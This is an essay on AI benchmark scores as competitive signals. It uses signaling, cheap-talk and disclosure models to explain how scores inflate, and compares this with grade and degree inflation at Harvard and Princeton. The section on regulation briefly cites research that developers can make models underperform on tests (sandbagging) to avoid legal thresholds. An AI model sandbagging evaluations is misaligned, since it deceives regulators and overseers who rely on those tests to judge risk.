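# AI benchmark scores as competitive signals, and how they inflate

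## What is a benchmark score, and who acts on it?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, describes benchmarks as central to how companies release and market AI. Benchmark results have also affected funding for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces a long slump in AI funding partly to poor results on a 1987 speech-recognition test from DARPA, the US military's research agency. It traces the revival to a neural network's win on the image-classification test ImageNet in 2012.

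Labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the leading models, now publish benchmark scores with almost every release. Outsiders cannot directly observe how good a new model is, so they infer it from the scores. Economists use the word "signal" for anything an informed party does or shows that lets others infer what they cannot observe. How much anyone can infer from a benchmark score depends on how the lab produced it and on what besides the model's quality could have raised it.

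### How a test becomes a number

Suppose an accounting institute publishes a test of 500 ledgers, each containing one error that a model must find and correct. A new model corrects 350 of them, and its developer announces a score of 70%. That score depends on several choices, and different choices would have given the same model a different score.

The institute first had to pick its items. If it took most of its ledgers from small shops, a score of 70% is weak evidence of how the model would handle a bank's books. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines several benchmarks into one "Intelligence Index" and revises the mix from time to time. Within two months, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, scored 61 on one version of the index (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra (max)*), 53 on the next, and 57 on the version launched in October (Artificial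 Analysis, 2026).

The score also depends on the grader, which can be a program that compares the corrected total with the right answer, or an accountant or second AI model that reads the correction and judges it. If the program accepts only totals with two decimal places and so rejects 15 sound corrections, a model that should have scored 73% gets 70%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists some tests that a program marks pass or fail and others that a language model marks against a rubric. In one coding test, failing any blocking check reduces the mark for that task to zero.

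The harness is the software, tools, prompts and limits within which a model runs during a test. A model with a spreadsheet program may correct ledgers that it would get wrong in plain text. Changing the prompt alone shifted scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 4 to 5%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Safety filters can also alter a result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are one underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. The previous generation had the same arrangement. Mythos 5 scored 88.0 and Fable 5 scored 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, according to R&D World (2026). Fable 5 scored lower because it handed a task to an older, weaker model whenever a safety filter fired.

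The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose the model always corrects 300 of the 500 ledgers, never corrects another 100, and corrects each of the remaining 100 half the time. With one attempt per ledger, it gets 350 right on average, or 70%. If a ledger counts when any of five independent attempts succeeds, each of those last 100 has a 1 − (1/2)⁵ chance of counting, about 97%, and the score rises to 79%. If all five attempts must succeed, the score falls to 61%.

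The last factor is compute, the amount of processing the tester allows. Current models can work longer on a problem if someone pays for it. Artificial Analysis spent $3,013.30 on a full run of the index on GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, in which the model produced 42 million tokens (fragments of words). Labs can spend much more. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on compute for a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark.

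Strictly speaking, a score belongs to a configuration rather than a model. Careful testers report the configuration along with the score. For example, when Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first on its test of office work, it specified maximum effort, named the fallback model, and reported that the fallback had taken over on 2% of tasks.

### Who ran the test

The benchmark score in a launch announcement comes from a lab running a public test on its own model. In principle, anyone can download the 500 ledgers and repeat the test. But the lab chose the harness, the effort setting, and which results to publish. Stanford HAI notes documented cases in which models did worse in independent tests than in their developers' reports.

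An outside evaluator removes some of that freedom by treating every model alike. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes using one harness for all models on a public coding test instead of each developer's own. Evaluators' choices still affect the ranking. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall on the index of Epoch AI, a research group, while Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

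Evaluators also depend on labs for access. When Anthropic released Fable 5, several independent groups could not fully test it because it refused some prompts and passed others to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows that on one benchmark, every prompt went to the weaker model.

A lab can also write its own test and publish nothing except the result. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which launched with a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for its predecessor. OpenAI gave no results for rival models and disclosed nothing about what the test contained or how anyone had vetted it. An internal test of this kind may well be a good instrument. Its items have probably not leaked onto the internet, and the lab can model them on what its customers really do. A reader simply has no way to find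 out. (A private test in the hands of an outside evaluator is a different thing, since there the evaluator withholds the items from the labs. Such tests, or tests with held-out answers, now make up 60% of Artificial Analysis's index.)

### Capability, progress and inflation

Readers use a benchmark score to learn about a model's latent capability, which is how good it is at the kind of work the benchmark represents. For the ledger test, this is skill at correcting the books of actual firms. A high rank does not establish how good a model is at that work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tried on tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard the organisation sets for an employee, including the two at the top of its own index. This is only one employer's standard, and a model can fall short of it and still be the best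 available. But someone hiring a bookkeeper would care about meeting the standard at least as much as about rank.

The lab cannot observe latent capability directly either, but it has much more evidence. It knows what was in the training data and whether anyone practised on similar ledgers. It also knows how many versions of the model it tried, which results it left out of the announcement, and how the model performs in internal tests and in customers' use. Little of this is public, and Stanford HAI finds that the most capable models are now among the least transparent. The lab's advantage still has limits. OpenAI, for example, publicly endorsed two coding benchmarks and later disowned both.

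A little notation helps to separate the reasons why a score might rise. Write

S = q + b + e

where S is the score, q is latent capability (the share of comparable real ledgers the model would correct), b is any lasting distortion in the way the test measures q, and e is random error, which averages out to zero over many repetitions.

Random error is easy to underestimate. If the developer reran the ledger test, luck on the 100 borderline items would typically shift the score by about one point. If the institute had also drawn a different 500 ledgers from the same pool, the typical shift would be about two points, so an uninflated score of 70% is compatible with anything from roughly 66% to 74%. Many real tests have fewer items. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which counts for a tenth of the Artificial Analysis index, has 66 tasks, so each is worth a point and a half.

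Score inflation is a rise in scores larger than the rise in the capability they are meant to measure, or growth in b in the notation. Suppose last year's model scored 60% on the ledger test and also corrected 60% of a batch of 500 fresh ledgers from working accounts departments. This year's model scores 75% on the test and 66% on the fresh batch. Of the 15-point rise in the test score, six points are ordinary progress and nine are inflation. The nine-point estimate is rough, with a standard error of about four points if the four results are treated as independent.

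Unlike bad luck, inflation does not go away with more repetitions. It also differs from a constant flaw. A grader that wrongly rejects the same 15 corrections from every model lowers all the scores by three points but leaves the comparison between them intact. In practice, the public usually sees only the 60% and the 75%, because nobody has published the fresh batch.

### Who acts on scores

Corporate buyers are the best-documented audience for benchmark scores, although the evidence is weaker than it can sound. Ganhotra writes that, according to a survey of 100 chief information officers, external benchmark scores have become a routine input to choosing a model. The source is almost certainly a May 2025 survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*. They make the more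 modest claim that companies increasingly use public rankings as a first filter, then run their own trials and ask their staff. They do not say what share of the 100 do so. One executive told them that "you still need to assess yourself", and another that most models now perform well enough for most tasks, which makes price more important.

A good score probably gets a model onto a buyer's shortlist, and other factors then decide the purchase. A place on the shortlist is still valuable. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), which reports Andreessen Horowitz's next survey, puts average yearly spending on language models at about $7 million per company, with $11.6 million expected the following year. It also reports that 81% of the companies were using or testing three or more families of models. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor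 in OpenAI, and its sample of large companies was not random, so these figures may well overstate what a typical firm spends.

There is less evidence about investors. Stanford HAI reports that major US technology stocks temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in value after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The model's strong performance at low cost alarmed investors, so benchmark results were only part of the news, though a cheap model with poor scores would hardly have moved the market. The episode doesn't show how much investors value an extra point on a benchmark.

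Journalists often report scores on launch day, before anyone outside the lab could have checked them. When The Decoder covered the release of Fable 5, it reported that the model scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 69.2% for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Ganhotra complains that the trade press treats such numbers as proof that a model is ready for business use. Reference works also take scores on trust. Stanford HAI draws partly on company disclosures and states that it assumes company-reported results are accurate.

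Governments have begun to write benchmarks into law. Eriksson and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, under which benchmarks should help to show that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure (Article 15) and to decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk (Article 51 and Annex XIII). The second use gives developers some reason to make a model look weaker than it is, because a high score can put it into a class with heavier legal duties. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can program a model to underperform on tests, a practice known as sandbagging.

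Labs also use scores themselves. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that evaluation results inform the company's decisions on deployment and safety, including those under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence on each model and recommends to the company's leaders whether it is safe enough to deploy. In August 2026, internal evaluations of the unreleased Astra, together with expert assessments, led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out "Critical" cyberattack capabilities, the framework's top level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company then paused any internal activities with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. An inflated score could cause a needless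 pause, a deflated one could lead the company to deploy a dangerous model, and outsiders could not check the score in either case.

The leading models now score so close together that it is hard to choose between them by score. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Stanford HAI found the top four labs within 25 points of each other in March 2026, down from about 97 a year earlier. Anthropic, in first place, led OpenAI, in fourth, by 22 points, which under the chess-style formula behind such ratings means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 times in 100. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, just over four percentage points separated the best model from the fifteenth, and several neighbours in the ranking differed by a tenth of a point or less. Scores on the Artificial Analysis index were also close in November, when Artificial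 Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 59. With gaps this small, two or three points of inflation can change a model's place in the ranking.

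## When can a signal tell strong producers from weak ones?

When the best models score two or three points apart, a buyer needs some reason to think the higher score belongs to the better model. In the standard economic account, a signal separates strong producers from weak ones when weak producers find it too expensive to imitate.

The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which considers an employer who cannot observe an applicant's productivity before hiring. The employer can see traits the applicant cannot change, such as age, and traits the applicant can change at a cost, such as education. Spence calls only the second kind signals. An applicant may get a degree because the higher wage makes it worthwhile, without thinking of it as a signal. Likewise, a lab may work to raise its benchmark scores without thinking of them as signals. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development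 Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) warns that if we treat every signal as deliberate, asking what one means amounts to accusing the sender.

In Spence's numerical example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Education does not change how much they produce. A quantity y of it costs the less productive workers y, in money and effort, and the more productive ones y/2. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* of education produces 2 and everyone else produces 1, and pays them those amounts. Workers then get either y* or no education, since any other amount adds cost without raising the wage. Reaching y* raises a worker's wage by 1, so the less productive workers get no education if y* is more than 1, and the more productive ones get y* if it is less than 2. For any threshold between 1 and 2, the employer's belief is therefore correct, because only the more productive workers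 reach it. This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which strong and weak producers send different signals, so observers can tell them apart.

The example works only if raising the signal takes a strong producer less money or effort than a weak one, which economists call the single-crossing condition. If education took everyone the same money and effort, everyone would get the same amount and the employer would learn nothing from it.

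Even when the condition holds, separation may not happen. Suppose half the workers are of each kind, and the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. If y* is below 0.5, all workers get that much education. They produce 1.5 on average, so the employer has no reason to change the pay scale. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which strong and weak producers send the same signal and observers can't use it to tell them apart. Spence concluded that a job requirement can persist indefinitely while conveying no information.

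### Two labs and a threshold

Suppose two labs, one strong and one weak, sell bookkeeping models and report scores on the 500-ledger test. A lab earns $10 million if buyers believe it is strong and $4 million if they believe it is weak. Either lab can reach some baseline score for free. Each point above the baseline costs the strong lab $100,000 and the weak lab $300,000. This difference in cost is plausible if the strong lab's model gets many extra ledgers right through general skill, while the weak lab has to work for each one.

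Convincing buyers that it is strong raises a lab's payoff from 4 to 10, a gain of 6. Each point above the baseline costs the weak lab 0.3, so it will pay for at most 6/0.3 = 20 points, and at exactly 20 it only breaks even. Each point costs the strong lab 0.1, so it will pay for up to 6/0.1 = 60. If buyers treat a lab as strong only when it beats the baseline by some threshold between 20 and 60 points, the strong lab will meet the threshold and the weak lab won't try. Buyers learn the same thing from a threshold of 20 as from one of 50, but the first costs the strong lab 2 and the second costs it 5.

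Now suppose someone starts selling practice ledgers in the format of the test, and training on them cuts the weak lab's cost to 0.12 a point. The weak lab will pay for up to 6/0.12 = 50 points, so the threshold has to rise to at least 50. Buyers who keep the threshold at 20 will mistake the weak lab for a strong one, since 20 points cost it only 2.4. A threshold can still separate the two labs, but the range that works has shrunk from 40 points to 10.

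The test also has a ceiling. If the baseline is already 60%, a lab can gain only 40 points. The weak lab can buy all 40 for 4.8 and earn an extra 6, so it would profit from reaching any score on the test. The strong lab would still profit from buying 50 points, but the test doesn't allow a gain that large. Making points cheaper for the strong lab as well would not help, because the lowest workable threshold depends only on the weak lab's costs. Spence described a related failure, in which workers can buy education only in blocks of one unit or three. One unit is cheap enough for every worker to buy, and three units cost the productive workers more than they gain.

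A score can still be informative when it does not fully separate strong labs from weak ones. Imagine many labs, half of them strong, and buyers who pay each lab according to the chance that it is strong. In one stable outcome, all the strong labs and a quarter of the weak ones pay to raise their scores by the full 40 points. Four in five of the top-scoring labs are then strong, so buyers pay each of them 8.8. A weak lab that spends 4.8 to reach the top keeps 4, the same as if it had stayed at the baseline. In another stable outcome, every lab pays to raise its score by 20 points, buyers pay each lab the average value of 7, and the scores do not help buyers tell which labs are strong. The arithmetic does not determine which outcome a market will reach.

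### Cheap talk

Labs also describe their models in words, and a false description is as easy to write as a true one. Economists call free, uncheckable statements "cheap talk". *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still carry some information if the speaker and the listener want similar things. In equilibrium, the speaker reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the listener can learn more when their interests are closer.

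Suppose model quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each lab wants buyers to think its model is 10 points better than it is, and it loses more the further their guess is from that target, in either direction. Labs can then credibly use at most two phrases, one meaning "below 30" and the other "above 30", which lead buyers to guess 15 and 65. A lab at exactly 30 wants buyers to guess 40, which is equally far from both guesses, so it has no reason to prefer either phrase. Labs below 30 do better with the first phrase and labs above 30 with the second. If labs wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, buyers could learn nothing from any phrase.

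Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that a speaker can reveal everything when the listener wants the same thing, but the listener learns nothing when one side's gain is the other's loss. A lab describing its model at launch is usually closer to the second case, since it wants buyers to think as highly of the model as possible, whatever the truth. If the phrase "our most capable model" impressed buyers, every lab would use it. A lab's advice about which of its models suits a task is more believable, because the lab gains little by steering a buyer to the wrong one. If it recommends one model to an accountant for spreadsheets and another for prose, the accountant can probably trust it.

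### Evidence a seller can withhold

In other markets, a seller can keep quiet but cannot lie, because the buyer can check. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may make any true statement about them. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should expect an empty box. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number. Grossman contrasts such statements with a doctor's claim, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can readily check.

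The same reasoning applies to benchmark scores. Suppose four labs have run the ledger test and scored 80, 60, 40 and 20, and buyers know the possible scores but not which lab got which. If all four keep quiet, buyers assume 50 for each, so the labs with 80 and 60 gain by publishing. Buyers then assume 30 for the two silent labs, so the one with 40 publishes too. Buyers can now infer that the last lab scored 20. Economists call this unraveling. It gives a sceptical reader reason to treat an omitted score as a bad one, particularly when the lab reported that benchmark for its last model and its rivals still report it.

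Unraveling can fail even when every reported number is honest. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who can conceal data but not misreport them, and showed that he discloses everything if communication is free and the buyer can detect any withholding. Readers of a launch announcement often can't detect it, because there are far more benchmarks than anyone would list and a lab may not have run the missing one.

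Suppose scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 are equally common, but half the labs never ran the test and outsiders cannot tell which. Labs that scored 20 or 40 can withhold their scores and look the same as labs that never ran the test. The average capability behind a missing score, on the same scale, is then about 43, a little below the overall average of 50 but far above the 20 that buyers would infer if they knew the lab had run the test. A missing score is therefore most suspicious when the lab almost certainly ran the test.

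People also seem to be less suspicious than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple disclosure game in which one player could reveal private information to another. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would act, and how much they withheld was closely related to those predictions. A corporate buyer with a technical team may be warier than a participant in an experiment, but buyers rarely get feedback that would correct them, because a lab that omits a score usually doesn't publish it later.

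### Exaggeration at a cost

A benchmark score is harder to fake than an unsupported claim but easier to fake than a count anyone can check. Kartik (2008) models this kind of signal in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. Senders can misrepresent their quality, but each further step away from the truth costs them more than the last. The cost could be a penalty if an auditor finds out, or the time and money it takes to manipulate the figures.

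In the equilibria that Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates. Receivers expect this and mark the claims down, so the exaggeration does not fool them on average. Senders keep exaggerating because receivers would mark down an honest claim too and conclude that the sender was worse than it is. Weaker senders still make different claims from one another, so receivers can work out how good each of them is. The strongest bunch together at the top of the scale, where they have no room left to exaggerate. When exaggerating hurts senders a lot, they come close to telling the truth, and when it hurts them very little, many of them join the bunch at the top.

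This describes benchmark scores better than pure cheap talk or pure disclosure does. A lab cannot simply announce 95% on a public test, since anybody might rerun it, but it can spend money to raise its score. Scores on the ledger test cannot exceed 100%.

### How much weight a score deserves

The receivers in Kartik's model know enough about senders' costs to correct for exaggeration, but real buyers seldom do. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) uses credit scores to illustrate the problem. A consumer who spreads her spending over several credit cards uses a smaller share of each card's limit, which raises her score without making her any less likely to default. A lender who sees only the score cannot tell her apart from someone whose finances have improved.

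In the notation S = q + b + e, let b now stand for gaming, meaning whatever a lab adds to its score without adding to capability. Suppose that capability q, gaming b and noise e vary independently across labs and that each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The best estimate of a lab's capability is then

estimated capability = average capability + w × (score − average score)

where the weight w is

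w = Var(q) / [Var(q) + Var(b) + Var(e)].

Var is the variance, which measures how widely labs differ on each quantity. With variances of 100 for capability, 0 for gaming and 25 for noise, w is 100/125 = 0.8, so a lab that scores 20 points above average is probably about 16 points better than average. If the variance of gaming rises to 75, w falls to 100/200 = 0.5, and the same lab is probably only 10 points better.

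Gaming also makes comparisons between labs less reliable. When two labs drawn from this population score 10 points apart, the higher scorer is the better one about 90% of the time without gaming and about 69% of the time with it. For a two-point gap, which is typical at the top of current rankings, gaming lowers the chance from 60% to 54%, only slightly better than a coin toss.

The formula for w includes the variance of gaming but not its average. If every lab inflates its score by 10 points, the variance of b is zero and the ranking doesn't change, as with the grader that marked every model down by three points. The inflation can still mislead someone who compares this year's models with last year's, or who needs 80% accuracy before letting a model work unsupervised, unless they know to subtract the 10 points. Unequal inflation is worse for the buyer because it mixes differences in gaming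 with differences in capability, and subtracting the same number from every score can't separate them.

The formula assumes that gaming is unrelated to capability, but it also matters which labs inflate their scores most. Suppose that, on top of any common amount, labs inflate by half a point for each point that their capability exceeds the average. The score then accounts for 90% of the variation in capability, up from 80% with no gaming, because the real differences have grown while the noise has stayed the same. If weaker labs inflate more, by half a point for each point they fall short of the average, the figure drops to 50%. So evidence that labs game a benchmark is not enough to show that the ranking is wrong without also knowing whether the weaker labs game it most.

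### Why higher stakes can make a score less informative

So far the amount of gaming has been fixed, but *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) makes it depend on how much the signal is worth. In its model, people or firms differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were watching, and their "gaming ability", which is how easily they can do more. For a lab, the natural action is the score its model would get without any effort to impress outsiders. A high score can come from a strong lab that did little gaming or from a mediocre lab that is good at it. The single-crossing condition fails because the effort a lab needs to raise its score no longer depends on capability alone. As the stakes rise, scores become more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural performance.

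The leading example in Frankel and Kartik's slides, *Improving Information*, shows why. A lab's payoff is

s × (readers' estimate of its natural score) − (x − η)²/γ

where s is the stakes, x the score it reaches, η its natural score and γ its gaming ability. If each extra point of score raises the readers' estimate by w, the lab keeps adding points until the next one costs as much as it brings in. That happens when

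x − η = s × w × γ / 2.

Inflation therefore grows with the stakes, the weight readers give the score, and the lab's gaming ability, γ. If all labs had the same γ, they would inflate their scores equally and their ranking would not change. Because γ differs between labs, higher stakes widen the gaps in inflation between them.

Suppose we treat natural score as capability and double the stakes in the case above, which had a gaming variance of 75 and a weight of 0.5. If readers kept the weight at 0.5, every lab would inflate twice as much, the gaming variance would quadruple to 300, and the right weight would be only 0.24. But readers who expect this will trust the score less, which gives labs less reason to inflate it. The gaming variance settles at about 154 and the weight at about 0.36. Readers' caution limits the inflation, but the score is still less informative than before the stakes rose.

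Frankel and Kartik also find that showing the signal to more observers can make it less informative to those who could already see it. Suppose researchers have long used the ledger test to follow progress. When customers and investors start looking at the scores too, labs have more to gain from a high score, and the researchers may learn less from it.

One remedy is for readers to give scores less weight than the statistics would justify. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that a decision-maker who commits to this in advance makes better decisions, because the labs, borrowers or students being scored then have less reason to manipulate the data. In the example before the stakes doubled, committing to a weight of about 0.43 instead of 0.5 cuts the average squared error of the estimate from 50 to about 47. This small gain is hard to secure, because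 each reader is tempted to return to a higher weight once the scores are in, and a single buyer among thousands has no effect on what labs do. A government that writes a benchmark into law could make the commitment, and perhaps so could a company that publishes a widely read index.

There is good evidence that higher stakes do not always make scores less informative. *Stakes and Signals* examines a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as a high-stakes entrance exam for top universities. The gap between rich and poor students' scores was wider on the high-stakes exam, which is consistent with wealthier students paying for test preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students later did in college. This may be because students who would have done well anyway got more of the preparation,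 as in the case above where the stronger labs inflate more. Students may also have tried harder when the result mattered, and so made fewer careless errors. Either could happen with AI benchmarks, so whether higher stakes make their scores more or less informative is an empirical question.

### Where benchmark scores fit these models

A score on a public benchmark is partly hard evidence, so the reasoning about omitted scores applies reasonably well. How the lab got the score is harder to check, and Kartik's costly exaggeration applies to that part. A score on a lab's own unpublished test, like OpenAI's for GPT-5.5, is closer to cheap talk, though the lab still risks its reputation.

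Whether benchmarks meet Spence's condition on costs is harder to judge. Each extra point probably does cost less for a lab with a stronger model. But a mediocre lab with plenty of money can buy practice data or more compute during the test, so its score reflects its budget as well as its model. Spence noted that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not others, because the cost of acquiring it may be related to one kind of ability but not another. By the same logic, a coding benchmark might separate labs well for a software company but poorly for an accountant.

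Another difference is that work on a benchmark can improve the model. In Spence's example education adds nothing to productivity, but a model that practises on ledgers may well become a better bookkeeper. Suppose practice raises the weak lab's test score from 50% to 70%, and its accuracy on fresh ledgers from 50% to 62%. A buyer who expects 70% accuracy will be disappointed, but less than if the model had stayed at 50%. Spence also considered productive education, and pointed out that if it is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily and it may stop working as a signal. The labs' scores could bunch together in the same way because all of their models had become good at bookkeeping, in which case the ranking would be of little use to the buyer but also less necessary.

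Spence assumed that applicants enter the job market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. The leading AI labs are few and release models every few months, so a lab that expects to sell to the same buyers again has a reason to signal honestly that Spence's applicants lack. But Spence's equilibrium also depends on employers hiring enough people to learn what a given level of education is worth, and buyers of AI models have less chance to learn what a given score is worth. By the time they know how well a model that scored 70% keeps their books, its developer has often released a new one, and the institute may have changed the test.

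## What happened when grades, degrees and school test scores inflated?

Employers and education officials have had decades to learn what degrees, grades and school tests are worth, and researchers have studied what happened as those signals inflated.

### Degrees

In *The Credential Society* (1979), the sociologist Randall Collins argued that American employers had raised their educational requirements mainly because more applicants had credentials, and much less because the work had become more technical. He compared credentials to a currency, which loses value as more of it circulates. Once weaker applicants can get a degree too, employers have to ask for a higher one to tell applicants apart.

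Joseph Fuller and Manjari Raman looked for this kind of inflation in job advertisements. In *Dismissed by Degrees* (2017), they found that 67% of US advertisements for production supervisors in 2015 asked for a college degree, while only 16% of people already doing the job had one. Many employers were probably using the degree as a filter, since most existing supervisors did the job without one. The comparison may overstate the change, because older supervisors started work when fewer people went to college, and an employer who asks for a degree can still hire someone without one.

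Employers may also ask for a credential without paying much more to people who have it. In *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (2014), Damon Clark and Paco Martorell compared students who barely passed the exams required for a diploma with students who barely failed. The two groups had almost the same skills, but those who passed were more likely to get the diploma. If employers used the diploma to judge skill, those who passed should have earned more later, but the study found little evidence that they did. Employers may not have checked whether applicants had a diploma, or they may have learned enough about them in other ways. The result applies to students near the pass mark, and a college degree could well be different.

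### Grades

Grades resemble a lab's own benchmark results more closely than degrees do, because a university grades its own students and benefits when they look good. *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2007) explains why a university might inflate grades even when employers know it has a reason to.

Imagine a school with 100 students. One year in three is strong, with 60 good students, and the rest are ordinary, with 30. Employers would pay $100,000 to a student they knew was good and $60,000 to one they knew was mediocre. They can see how many A's the school gives, but not how many good students it has. The school wants all its graduates to earn more, but it gives a good student's salary three times the weight of a mediocre student's, perhaps because star alumni bring donations and prestige.

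In an ordinary year, the school can honestly give 30 A's, or it can give 60, as it would in a strong year. If employers took 60 A's at face value, the school could get 30 mediocre students an extra $40,000 each without lowering the good students' pay. But if it inflated in every ordinary year, employers would cut their offers to A students to about $86,700, and the good students' loss, which the school counts three times, would exceed the mediocre students' gain. In equilibrium, the school inflates in half of all ordinary years, and employers who see 60 A's pay $90,000 for each A student. Inflating then gains 30 mediocre students $30,000 each and loses 30 good students $10,000 each, which cancel out under the school's weighting.

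The school would be better off if it could commit to honest grading. It gains nothing from inflation in ordinary years, and in strong years its 60 good students earn $90,000 instead of the $100,000 they deserve. Chan and colleagues show that schools inflate more often if some employers take grades at face value, and less often if employers are likely to spot mediocre students who have A's. Inflation can also spread when student quality tends to rise and fall together across schools, because easy grades at one school then make easy grades at another more believable.

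A column on VoxEU argues that letting schools inflate grades may encourage them to invest more in teaching, a benefit that such models leave out. Employers could end up better off even though grades are less informative.

*Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025) reports that A's rose from 24% of all undergraduate grades at Harvard in 2005 to 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. An A now places work only in the top three-fifths, rather than in roughly the top quarter as it did in 2005. Prize committees sometimes rely on confidential letters to learn which A students stood out, and students take on extra academic credentials and activities to distinguish themselves.

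A rising share of A's does not prove that grades have risen faster than the quality of the work. Harvard students reported spending 6.3 hours a week outside class on each course in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015, so some may have earned their higher grades. Across the country, grades rose at high schools but fell at four-year colleges in the decades after 1972, according to *Is the Sky Falling?* (2013), which draws on four nationally representative samples. The best evidence of inflation at Harvard is Claybaugh's survey of instructors, in which about half of respondents said they could not give students the grades their work had earned, and most of the others said it was difficult.

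Instructors compete for students, because full courses bring teaching jobs for graduate students and sometimes new faculty posts. They also fear poor course evaluations. In Harvard's data, grades only weakly predicted those evaluations, but instructors thought higher grades would improve them and so graded more leniently. A lab might likewise work to gain benchmark points that its customers hardly notice.

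Princeton had tried to reverse the trend two decades earlier. In 2004, when about 47% of its grades were in the A range, its faculty voted 156 to 84 for an "expectation" that each department would keep the share under 35% (Marks, *Princeton Adopts Grading Limits*). The recommended maximum for independent work was 55% (Eisgruber, 2013, *Charge to the Ad Hoc Committee to Review Policies Regarding Assessment*). The share of A's in undergraduate courses fell to 41.8% for 2010–13, still above the target, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Fresh Look at Grading*. The policy did not cause all of that fall, since grades had started to drop a year before it began.

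The faculty abandoned the target in 2014. Princeton University's *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy* (2014) reports that a review committee found no measurable harm to students' chances of jobs or graduate places. Employers and admissions staff may have allowed for the tougher grading or looked mostly at other things. The committee objected to the stress on students, who felt they were competing for a limited supply of A's, and to the impression the numerical target made on applicants. Many people mistook the target for a fixed quota in every course, and even Claybaugh's report describes it as a hard limit on A's in a single course.

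Two-thirds of Princeton's course grades are now in the A range, according to *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight* (Cipriano, 2026). The chair of the 2014 committee told Cipriano that it may have been "overly optimistic" to leave the matter to departments. Princeton University says some instructors now use the A+, rather than the A, to mark the top few students in a class.

Harvard first urged faculty to grade more strictly, in Claybaugh's report. The share of A's then fell to 53.4% in the autumn of 2025, according to Fox News, which cited the student newspaper. Members of the grading committee still wanted a binding rule. *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)*, an account from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, quotes one of them arguing that appeals to grade more strictly have small and temporary effects, and that junior staff are harmed most by acting alone.

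In May 2026, Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 to cap A grades. *Harvard admits it was too easy to get A grades, vows crackdown* (Willingham, 2026) describes the cap as among the most ambitious such efforts by a major university. From autumn 2027, an instructor may give A's to 20% of a class plus four more students, which allows six A's in a seminar of ten and 34 in a lecture course of 150. Harvard FAS expects A's to fall to about a third of letter grades (*Faculty decisively approve grading changes*). Instructors can avoid the cap by grading a course only as satisfactory/unsatisfactory. Harvard will reassess the policy after three years, according to CBS News' *Harvard will cap number of A grades awarded*.

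The cap should make an A more informative about a student's rank in the class. It will make A's less useful for tracking progress, because a class that improves cannot earn a larger share of them. Students may also bunch together at A-minus, which has no cap. The faculty also adopted a finer measure, an average percentile rank, but Harvard will use it only for honours and prizes. Employers won't see it because it won't appear on transcripts.

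### School tests

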